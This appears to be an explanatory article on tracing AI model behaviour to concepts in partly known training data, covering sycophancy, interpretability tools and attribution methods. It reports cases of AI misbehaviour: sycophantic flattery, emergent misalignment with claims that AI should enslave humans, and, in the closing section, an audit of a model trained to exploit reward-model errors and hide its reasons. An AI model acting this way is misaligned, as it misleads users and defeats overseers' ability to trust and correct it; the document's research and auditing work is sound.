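# Tracing an AI model's behaviour to concepts in its training data when that data is only partly known

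## What does it mean to trace a model's behaviour to a concept in its training data?

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to something a trained AI model does. Much of the work deals with single documents and single outputs, such as which web pages contributed to one factual answer. Concept attribution instead credits a behaviour, or a pattern inside the model, to a concept wherever that concept appears in the training data. A concept here is an idea, topic, style or trait that a person can recognise in text or images and name. Developers who know which concepts produced a fault can change the data, but otherwise they have to patch the finished model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that such patches are brittle. For example, people have got around safety training by putting a question in the past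 tense.

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, praise their plans and drop correct answers when a user objects. Researchers call this sycophancy, and they disagree about where it comes from.

### Where flattery could enter

Most chatbots are trained in similar stages. In pretraining, a neural network processes an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts the next word better. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant. That training happens in post-training, which starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the developer trains the model on prompts paired with good answers written by people or other models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, reward-based training, in three steps: the model writes answers to a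 prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely. The ratings are often based on human preferences, meaning people's choices between two answers. Some developers skip the rating and train directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

The usual suspected cause of sycophancy is preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can have this effect. If people prefer answers that agree with them, a reward learned from their choices will score agreement highly, and training against that reward amplifies it. This fits what happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, so flattering that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI named a new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as a likely contributor.

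*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the suspicion that preference training makes models sycophantic. It used three families of models whose developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each training stage. On three sycophancy tests, the models' scores at the end of supervised fine-tuning were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

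Part of the disagreement comes from treating flattery as a single behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 checkpoints and found that every base model already shifted towards a claim inserted in the question, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from someone unreliable. The tendency to give up a stated answer because the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. So where the flattery came from depends on which of these behaviours is measured.

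### Concepts inside the model

Researchers can compare checkpoints to find out when in training a behaviour appeared. To connect the behaviour to concepts in the data, they also need a way to recognise a concept by examining the model.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in that space, called a concept direction, and activations lie further along it when the concept is present.

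Yang and colleagues found one for sycophancy with 450 questions in which a fictional user describes their background and opinions and then asks the model to choose option A or B. They ran each question through the model twice, once ending in the letter that agrees with the user and once in the other letter, and averaged the difference:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(pᵢ, agree) − a(pᵢ, disagree)]

Here N is the number of questions and a(p, c) is the activation at answer letter c after prompt p. Everything except the answer cancels. The agreeing letter was A in exactly half the questions, so v does not just encode the letter A.

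Steering tests whether the direction affects what a model writes by adding or subtracting it while the model runs. A separate language model scored the responses to 20 open-ended prompts for sycophancy on a 100-point scale. Adding the direction raised the score of SmolLM3, a small open model, from 23 to 49.5. The same addition changed the score of OLMo 3, also an open model, by less than a point, although subtracting the direction lowered it from 27.2 to 16.2.

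Two other common tools are probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses activations using a few active units out of many. Each unit, together with the direction it represents, is called a feature, and people can often interpret it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a successful probe shows that some information can be decoded from the activations, not that the model uses it, and that a sparse feature may help reconstruct activations without playing a part in the model's computation. Steering is better evidence that the model uses a direction, but it doesn't show which training texts produced that direction.

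Those texts may look nothing like the behaviour. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces broadly harmful behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work by Wang and colleagues, who found sparse-autoencoder features for a "misaligned persona" that predict and control the effect.

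### The quantity an attribution estimates

Behind any claim that a concept produced a behaviour stands a comparison with a second model, one that usually nobody has trained. Write D for the full training data, D_c for the part of it that carries the concept c, T for the training procedure, and B for a number that measures the behaviour, such as the share of objections to which a chatbot gives way. Then:

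effect of c on B = B(T(D)) − B(T(D without D_c))

Suppose the chatbot gives way 60% of the time, and a twin trained without any flattering text gives way 45% of the time. The flattering text then accounts for 15 percentage points. Training the twin to measure this difference is called a retraining test. This is very expensive for a large model, so most methods estimate the difference instead, commonly with influence functions, which are formulas for how a model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) defines the effect of any subset of the data in the same way, and treats this definition as an ideal that practical methods relax.

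A concept can affect a behaviour without being its only cause, as Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) stress in *Rewriting History*, and removing the concept need not eliminate the behaviour. Effects also need not add up, so the 15 points are not a share of a fixed total. If a corpus holds two near-identical flattering dialogues, deleting one may change almost nothing because the other remains, while deleting both changes a good deal. Many practical methods ignore such interactions because they score each example alone and sum the scores. This is riskier for a concept spread over thousands of documents than for a fact found in three.

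The formula also leaves several decisions unstated. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, list which behaviour to measure, how to change the data, and which training process turns that change into a new model. They used an image classifier simple enough that they could compute effects almost exactly. When they varied one decision at a time, they usually got a different ranking of the training examples. Ranking examples by the effect of a single training step was nearly unrelated to ranking them by the effect of re-optimising the model. The two rankings measure different effects, so their disagreement doesn't mean that either was estimated badly.

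Tracing behaviour to a concept also requires deciding which documents carry the concept and what, if anything, should replace them. Deleting every document that contains flattery also deletes everything else in those documents. In a study of gender bias, Nadkarni and colleagues instead edited the text, swapping the gender of pronouns in documents that mention certain professions, and then repeated that part of training. Reward-based training makes tracing harder still because the model learns from answers it writes itself. When a model's learning shapes its later training data, removing one early example also changes what follows, and *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) counts that change as part of the example's effect.

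### Containing, resembling and causing

People easily confuse three claims about training data: that it contains a concept, that it resembles the model's output, and that it caused the behaviour. Only the claim about cause concerns the difference defined above.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which the three differ. They trained small language models from scratch on about 2.4 million sentences of Wikipedia and studied 15 points of English grammar. For each, they set aside the sentences that contained the construction, used influence functions to pick 60,000 of the remaining ones, deleted those and trained again with the same starting parameters and data order. Accuracy on that point of grammar fell a median of about 12 percentage points further than it did after deleting a matched random set. It fell less when they instead deleted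 60,000 sentences that shared vocabulary with the test items, or 60,000 that contained the construction itself, which they could test in only the five cases with enough such sentences. Direct examples may still matter, since the experiment removed only some of them and the rest may have been enough for the model to learn from.

Sometimes a concept appears in the training data because models already showed the behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to favour goblins and gremlins in metaphors. A search of the fine-tuning data for one of them, GPT-5.5, found many examples with those words. But OpenAI traced the origin of the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers with creatures in them higher. By its account, text from models with the habit could then pass into later fine-tuning data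 and strengthen the habit.

Training data can also change how a model behaves towards a concept that never appears in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, prompted a model to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, removed everything except plain sequences, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The transfer generally failed between models with different starting parameters, which suggests that the numbers contain nothing about owls that a reader could find. Searching the dataset for keywords or labelling it by topic would therefore not reveal the link to owls.

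Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, distinguish the "similarity hypothesis", the near-truism that a model's predictions resemble its training data, from the "data attribution hypothesis", that one can attribute specific behaviours to a specific and usually small set of training examples. They compared a 6.9-billion-parameter model with its own pretraining corpus. The model predicted a text better where similar training text was denser if they estimated density from the text's nearest neighbours, but worse if they estimated it from a random subset of the corpus. Because the direction of the correlation depends on how density is estimated, it is poor evidence for a causal claim.

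Yang and colleagues also measured resemblance in their flattery research. They ran samples of training text through each model and scored how far the activations lay along the sycophancy direction. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. They call such scores suggestive and "not in and of themselves causally definitive", and they did not retrain a model without those datasets. The top datasets also contain many words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect a cheerful tone.

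### One run or the average of many

A model's parameters start at random values and its training data is usually shuffled, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Biderman and colleagues point out that attribution can therefore mean either how changing the data would affect the model on average, across new training runs with reshuffled data, or how an example affected the particular model that was actually trained. They add that researchers often conflate the two.

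The answers differ because data seen later in training has more influence on the final model. Suppose a batch of flattering dialogues arrives in the last hours of a run. The dialogues will have a large effect on that model. If the data were reshuffled and the model retrained many times, they would fall at different points in the sequence, and their average effect would be smaller. A developer deciding whether to keep the dialogues for the next model probably wants the average effect, while someone explaining the chatbot that people are using now wants the effect in the single run that produced it.

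Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, put the same point in terms of error. If f is the output of a retrained model and f̂ is a method's prediction of it, then

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

where E is the average over training runs. A better method can shrink the squared gap between f̂ and E[f]. Var(f), the variation from run to run, comes from chance, and no account of the data will remove it. Fix the starting parameters and the data order, and Var(f) becomes zero, which makes an exact answer about one model possible in principle. Dai and colleagues held both fixed within each comparison and then repeated the whole thing from five different starting points, which gives some of each.

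The order of training also matters in the dispute over flattery. Yang and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training, and conclude that it exposed the models to far more sycophantic text. But preference training comes later, and simply counting examples gives the later ones no extra weight.

### When part of the data is missing

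So far we have assumed that the training data D is fully known. For most models, an investigator can inspect only the documented part of D. Which parts are documented can differ considerably between models.

Sometimes the developer discloses nothing useful. Yang and colleagues faced this problem indirectly. A sizable portion of the fine-tuning text in their open models came from leading commercial models whose detailed recipes are inaccessible, so they could not tell whether preference training in those models had passed flattery on to the open ones. A summary of the data by category is a little better. Biderman and colleagues observe that where developers release or describe their training data, at least 90% of it is often English. That figure helps in judging claims about languages but not in finding flattery.

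Sometimes only a sample of the training data is known, either because the developer released no more or because nobody examined more. Yang and colleagues, for example, scored 3,000 of SmolLM3's pretraining texts. A random sample of that size has about a 74% chance of missing a concept that occurs in one text out of 10,000.

Yang and colleagues also studied Tülu 3, whose fine-tuning data is public but which was built on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining corpus is not. In place of that corpus, they scored text from an open dataset. A dataset used this way is a substitute corpus, and any conclusion drawn from it about the real corpus assumes that the two are alike.

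Even having every document isn't enough to trace a behaviour to a concept if nobody knows which concepts the documents contain. When Madsen and colleagues set out to train a model around named concepts, they found no suitable concept library at the scale of modern pretraining data, so they built Atlas, a labelling system that has tagged over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with more than 33,000 concepts.

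Finally, the record of the training can be incomplete. OpenAI mentioned the thumbs-up reward used to train GPT-4o but did not publish how much weight it carried or which conversations it scored. The order of the data can also be missing. Nadkarni and colleagues' method, which replays a stretch of pretraining with edited text, requires the exact sequence of batches, saved checkpoints and the internal state of the training algorithm. Even the fully open projects publish the prompts and rewards from their reinforcement learning stages without the answers the models wrote, so Yang and colleagues had no text to score for those stages.

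## How does knowing the training data help explain a model's internal representations?

Investigators who have the training data can check how often words and facts occur in it. This frequency partly explains why a model represents some concepts in a simple form that is easy to find and others in a tangled one. But the text that researchers use to study a model also affects the patterns they find, so it is hard to tell which ones belong to the model.

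### How often a fact has to appear

Suppose a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Call its activations for Miles Davis in a middle layer s, and the last-layer activations that produce the word "trumpet" o. Many non-linear steps lie in between. For some kinds of fact, though, one linear formula gives nearly the same result for almost every subject:

o ≈ Ws + b

The grid of numbers W and the list b stay the same for every musician. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimated W and b from eight examples for each of about two dozen kinds of fact. They then used the formula to edit s to try to make the model answer "guitar" instead, and recorded how often the edit worked.

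To explain why it worked for some kinds of fact and failed for others, they counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training text of three open models. The counts correlated strongly with the success of the edits (r = 0.82), more strongly than counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Edits worked more than 90% of the time once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times in the data of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times for the similarly sized GPT-J and 4,000 times for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo. The timing of those appearances made little difference, and kinds of fact that passed the threshold in the first 2% of OLMo's training usually had a good linear form by then.

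That rules out longer training alone as the explanation for linear forms. It doesn't prove that frequency causes them, because Merullo and colleagues did not add mentions of an obscure fact and train again. Frequently mentioned facts may also appear in a wider variety of sentences, and that variety could be the cause. A model can also know a fact without representing it linearly. The larger OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. An investigator who looks only for linear forms could therefore miss much of what a model knows about rare subjects.

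If the frequency of a name in the training data affects how a model represents it, it should be possible to estimate the frequency from the representation. Merullo and colleagues fitted a regression on OLMo, whose training data they could count, and applied it to GPT-J, treating GPT-J's data as unknown. Its estimates of how often a name occurred were within a factor of ten of the actual count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression that used only GPT-J's confidence and accuracy, and 31% for guessing the average frequency. When they fitted the regression on GPT-J and applied it to OLMo, the result was 49%, compared with 41% for both alternatives. Single estimates can be far off. Princess Diana's name occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's data, but the regression estimated 5,826 based on her connection to Prince William and 131 based on her connection to Prince Harry.

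Counting works for facts about named people and places. Most questions have no such names to count, and people can word them in many ways. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore measured how much similar text surrounds a test item, with a standard estimate of density:

density(q) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(xᵢ, q)

Here q is the test item and each xᵢ is one of n pieces of training text. A separate, small language model converts them all to points in space. K is large for points close to q and shrinks with distance. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on data that included paraphrases or exact copies of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Density rose around these questions and predicted which questions the model would answer better.

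The link was much weaker in ordinary pretraining data with nothing planted in it. The density of nearby text did not predict how well the 6.9-billion-parameter model anticipated the wording of the MMLU questions, and was only slightly related to how well the model anticipated the correct answers. So the measure is good at detecting leaked test questions, which are close copies, but less useful for a concept like flattery, which a corpus can express in thousands of dissimilar ways.

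### Statistics that predict a shape

Frequency helps to predict whether a concept has a simple representation. Finer statistics can predict what the representation looks like. In many language models, for instance, the twelve months lie around a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this from how often words appear near each other. If Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of two words and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which they occur close together, then

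log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

measures how far they attract each other beyond chance. Word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector, learn their vectors from what is roughly a table of these values.

For months, the value depends almost entirely on the gap between them. January attracts February about as much as June attracts July. February's row in the table is therefore January's row shifted along by one place, and a table built like that has waves as its main components. The slowest waves are the strongest, and they give month number t the coordinates

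(cos(2πt/12), sin(2πt/12))

The mathematics places the twelve months at evenly spaced points on a circle. Years don't wrap around as months do, so the same mathematics places them along an open curve with ripples. Both shapes matched those found in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model.

The theory explains the circles, which researchers had already observed. It also made new predictions, including how fast a probe's error in reading the year should fall as it uses more of the waves, and tests on word embeddings confirmed them. The proofs cover only word embeddings. For large language models, the evidence is that the shapes match those the theory predicts.

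Karkada and colleagues also tried to break the circle by deleting every sentence that mentions two months, but it survived in embeddings with a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the effect of the time of year on how many other words are used. A word like "snow" occurs more often near some months than others, so embeddings can still capture the order of the months without sentences that state it directly. A retraining test that removed only the explicit statements of a concept could therefore find almost no effect, even if the concept came entirely from the data. The grammar experiment by Dai and colleagues is consistent with this, since deleting indirect evidence did more damage than deleting direct examples.

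For a stricter test, researchers can invent the process that generates the data, work out what a model should represent, and only then look inside. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this with a process that moves at random between three hidden states and emits A, B or C as it goes. An ideal observer sees only the letters. The best it can do is to hold a probability for each hidden state, written as a list η, and revise the list after every letter x:

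η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1)

T(x) is a table giving, for each hidden state, the chance of emitting x and moving to each possible next state. The 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. Three probabilities that sum to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and for this process the points an observer can reach form a fractal.

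Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next letter. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in its final layer to the triangle, and the mapped points formed the fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which probabilities belonged to which input, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the fitting procedure probably did not produce the fractal by itself.

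Shai and colleagues found that a model trained on data from a second process retained more information than it needed to predict the next symbol. In that process, some of the observer's states give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the model's activations closely tracked distances between the observer's states (R² = 0.95) and tracked differences in next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31), although this pattern appeared only when they combined activations from all layers. Nobody can write down the hidden states behind a crawl of the web, so predictions this exact are available only for artificial data.

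### Missing and unstable features

Sparse autoencoders find features without anyone choosing a concept first, and how often a concept appears in the training data affects which features they find. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders of three sizes on the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest autoencoder, which had 34 million features.

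They then checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts usually had a feature and rare ones usually did not. The chance of finding a feature passed 50% when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million in use, so a concept needed to appear roughly once in every 12 million words to have an even chance. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion words would need an autoencoder with about a billion features in use. The model may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own, because several broader features can identify it together.

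This result has two possible explanations, because a sparse autoencoder has its own training text, which researchers run through the finished model. Anthropic used text very similar to Sonnet's pretraining data, so a concept that was rare for Sonnet was also rare for the autoencoder, and either rarity could explain a missing feature. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* shows that the autoencoder's text matters by comparing two autoencoders for the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. The autoencoder trained on chat data reconstructed the "refusal direction", a concept direction for declining a request, better than the one trained on web text, and its features were more useful for steering refusals.

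The amount of training text also affects which features an autoencoder learns, though the usual quality checks can miss this. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5 million to 500 million tokens and compared each smaller run with the largest. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched a feature in the 500-million-token version. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

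They also varied which activations they kept. Picking activations that were as different from one another as possible, instead of picking at random, produced features whose automatic labels scored higher in 79% of comparisons. Random picks gave better reconstruction, so an autoencoder's features can become easier to label while the autoencoder becomes less faithful to the model.

More data would not necessarily settle which features an autoencoder learns either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs with different amounts of data converge on the same features if, among other conditions, a single best set exists and training finds it. Experiments with random seeds, the numbers that fix an autoencoder's starting values, suggest that training often does not find a single best set in practice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*,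 changed only the seed, keeping the data and its order the same. Two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features, and larger autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Many of the unshared features had sensible interpretations, so being interpretable does not show that a feature would appear again with another seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their figure is higher partly because they used a looser definition of a match and smaller autoencoders, which Paulo and Belrose also found to overlap more. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group almost never did.

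The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Switching them off harmed the model's predictions less than switching off a quarter as many stable features. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region differently.

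When tracing a feature back to training data, it is easy to check whether the feature reappears across seeds. If a flattery feature reappears, the attribution refers to something stable, but if it appears only once, the attribution may describe one arbitrary way of dividing up the activations. This risk is greatest for rare concepts, because they are less likely to have a feature at all and features that seldom activate are less likely to recur.

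### How a corpus shapes a label

Researchers still have to name a feature, even if it reappears in every run. They usually collect the texts that activate it most and base the name on what those texts have in common, which requires a corpus to draw the texts from.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the label given to a neuron can depend on the corpus used to interpret it. The researchers studied single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs when they came from a set of questions on the website Quora. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Someone who searched only one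 of these collections would have had a clear and confident label for the neuron.

Other neurons also showed different patterns in different corpora, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four. Directions chosen at random looked just as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators agreed that the top ten sentences shared a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, and that randomly drawn sentences shared one in 14% of sets.

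Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Each corpus also occupies its own part of the space, so the furthest sentences differ from one corpus to the next. Some directions track a concept across corpora, but others track it only within one. In the novels, 27% of the word-neuron pairs they checked showed the word becoming steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% showed a steady change in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

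Wikipedia and that collection of novels are also BERT's training data. Having the right data is therefore not enough if a researcher searches only one part of it. Investigators who rank texts from a substitute corpus by how strongly they activate a feature run the same risk, with texts the model may never have been trained on.

### Computation or data

Labels for a model's features can look convincing even when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the parameters with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained sparse autoencoders on these randomized models and ran a common automatic test of the features. In this test, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a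 description of it. The description is good if the language model can use it to tell which words in new passages activate the feature. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones.

Heap and colleagues also replaced a trained model's input with noise, so that a word no longer had the same vector each time it appeared. Scores fell almost to chance, which suggests that orderly input mattered more than trained parameters in this test. One explanation they offer is that text is already sparse, meaning that any given word or topic is usually absent, and that even a random network preserves much of this structure, which an autoencoder can then find.

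In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract concepts, whereas features in the random networks responded to only one or a few words in every layer. A feature for the word "wonderful" might therefore exist without any training, so a feature that responds to flattery in many different wordings is better evidence of learning.

Some structure in a model's activations is a surface pattern of the input, some reflects how the model processes that input, and some exists mainly in researchers' minds. There is no general method for telling these apart, and Biderman and colleagues treat this as an open problem for the whole field.

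Researchers can use training data to explain a model's internal representations when they wrote the process that generates the data. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reuses the three-state process from Shai and colleagues. The final layer's activations again match the fractal predicted from that process. Partway through the network, the activations form a different fractal. The paper attributes this to how attention, the transformer's mechanism for combining information from earlier tokens, adds up weighted vectors. The shape in the final layer therefore follows from the data, while the intermediate shape also depends on how the network calculates.

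With natural text, researchers must use less direct checks. One is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network and discount whatever appears there too. Biderman and colleagues also recommend testing an interpretation on text unlike the text that suggested it, chosen so that the proposed mechanism and the likely shortcuts give different results. Such a test would suit the sycophancy direction that Yang and colleagues found, which may partly track a cheerful tone. If the direction tracks flattery, a cheerful reply that contradicts the user should score low on it, and a gloomy reply that gives in should score high.

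Some of a model's internal structure can be understood only by looking at how training unfolded. Image researchers once hoped to understand networks through neurons that respond to a single class of object. Biderman and colleagues recount later work which found that these neurons harm a network's performance and are left over from an early phase of training. Discovering this required checkpoints saved during training, and even the finished network and a complete copy of its training data would not have been enough without them.

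## Do training records help investigators find the cause of a behaviour?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a chatbot to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who knew nothing about its training, to find out why it behaved oddly. The three teams given the training data all found the cause. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. The training records helped, but the cause was unusually easy to recognise once someone had found the right documents.

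### An audit with a known answer

The hidden objective was to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the separate networks that rate a chatbot's answers during RLHF. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) invented 52 of these errors, such as favouring any recipe that contains chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They used a language model to write articles, paper abstracts and company memos about the errors, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's chatbots, on these documents. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to hide its reasons for doing so.

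The finished model also exploited the other five errors much more often than before, although no training example had demonstrated them. It had apparently learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models are said to score highly, rather than just 47 separate habits. When Marks and colleagues repeated the training without the documents, the tendency was much weaker. They therefore knew from a retraining test that the documents were a cause before anyone started looking for one.

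The three teams with data received a pretraining corpus of 4.5 million sequences, about one in 10,000 of which came from the planted documents. They also received the roughly 70,000 examples used for supervised fine-tuning and about 10,000 high-scoring answers from reinforcement learning. To win, a team had to attribute the model's behaviour to known errors in reward models and list more than 90% of those errors.

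| Team | Access | Route | Time spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters, data, sparse autoencoders | Inspected features active on a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours | 1.5 hours, one researcher | Found the cause |
| 2 | Parameters, data, sparse autoencoders | Catalogued odd answers, then followed the features active in them | 11 hours, 31 researcher-hours | Found the cause |
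| 3 | Parameters and data, no sparse autoencoders | Tricked the model into giving hints, then searched the data | 6 hours, 10 researcher-hours | Found the cause |
| 4 | Messages to the model only | Questioned the model | Over 14 hours, over 70 researcher-hours | Failed, and identified under 15% of the behaviours |

Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team. One member found the planted documents in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake, so the organisers split the team to let the rest continue.

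Both teams used sparse autoencoders to search the training data. They ran a prompt through the model, listed the features that became active, and read the training texts that activated each feature most strongly. Team 1 went through almost 200 features before finding one whose top texts were about errors in reward models. Team 2 started from a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film. The team then found more odd behaviours by examining features with similar directions. When it put a list of these behaviours into a prompt, the eighth most active feature was one for reward-model errors.

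Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answer, as a private note about what not to mention, and let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, the fictitious source of the 52 errors. The team planned to search the data for those terms, but first found a planted document by searching for the name "Carlos Mendoza". The language model that wrote the documents had overused the name, so this shortcut would probably not exist in a real audit.

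Marks and colleagues describe using features as a form of training data attribution with two steps, from a behaviour to a structure inside the model and from there to training texts. But Team 1 could have got the same result with a much simpler method, semantic search, which uses a small separate model to rank documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. When the query was Team 1's sentence, a planted document ranked 20th. The search did not use the audited model, so Team 1's success is weak evidence that the feature revealed something hidden inside that model.

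Features worked better than semantic search when the behaviour and its cause had little in common on the surface. Anthropic's summary of the audit, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), gives the example of an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. A semantic search for the recipe finds other recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes the recipe relate to reward-model errors, and the texts that activate those features most strongly are the planted documents. Marks and colleagues could also steer the model with each feature and measure the effect on the odd text. They could identify the right features by the size of the effect, but its direction was often wrong, with some features suppressing the behaviour they should have promoted. They could not explain why.

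The data also helped investigators rule out explanations. Team 4 noticed suspicious signs, including that the model rated its own sycophancy 8.5 out of 10 on average, but could not rule out that someone had trained the model on each odd habit. Anyone with the fine-tuning data could see that it looked like ordinary chat and did not demonstrate all of the habits.

Team 3 had the model's parameters but never used them, so the main difference between its resources and Team 4's was the data. But this compares only two teams, and Team 4's researchers came from outside Anthropic. The planted documents also stated the cause outright and sat next to each other in the corpus, so finding one revealed several. Marks and colleagues expect real objectives to arise from a mixture of training data that may never state them, and doubt that keyword searches would be much use on real pretraining data.

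### Looking for the cause inside the model

Some later work on the same audit tried to do without the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that translates activations into ordinary text. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

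FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many activations. FVE, the fraction of variance explained, is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it is perfect. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. A description can score well without being true or even readable. The researchers kept the descriptions readable by first training the tool on summaries of text and then penalising large departures from that style.

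Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a tool that describes a model's activations in words. Auditing agents, which are language models that investigate on their own, used it to examine a variant of Haiku with a hidden objective. They found the cause in 12% to 15% of runs without access to the training data. Without the tool, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found references to this as a known reward-model bias in the descriptions of its activations.

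An earlier agent, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, solved the same audit 13% of the time, or 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. The earlier agent could search the training data, but it also ran on a different language model, so the similar success rates do not show that the new tool is as good as access to the data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a better comparison by giving their own agents different parts of the data. Agents with only the pretraining corpus often searched for "reward model" and found the planted documents almost immediately, so the new tool didn't help them. Agents that also had the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data did worse because they expected the fault to come from post-training and mostly looked there. Investigators of sycophancy could make the same mistake, since preference training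 is usually suspected of causing it.

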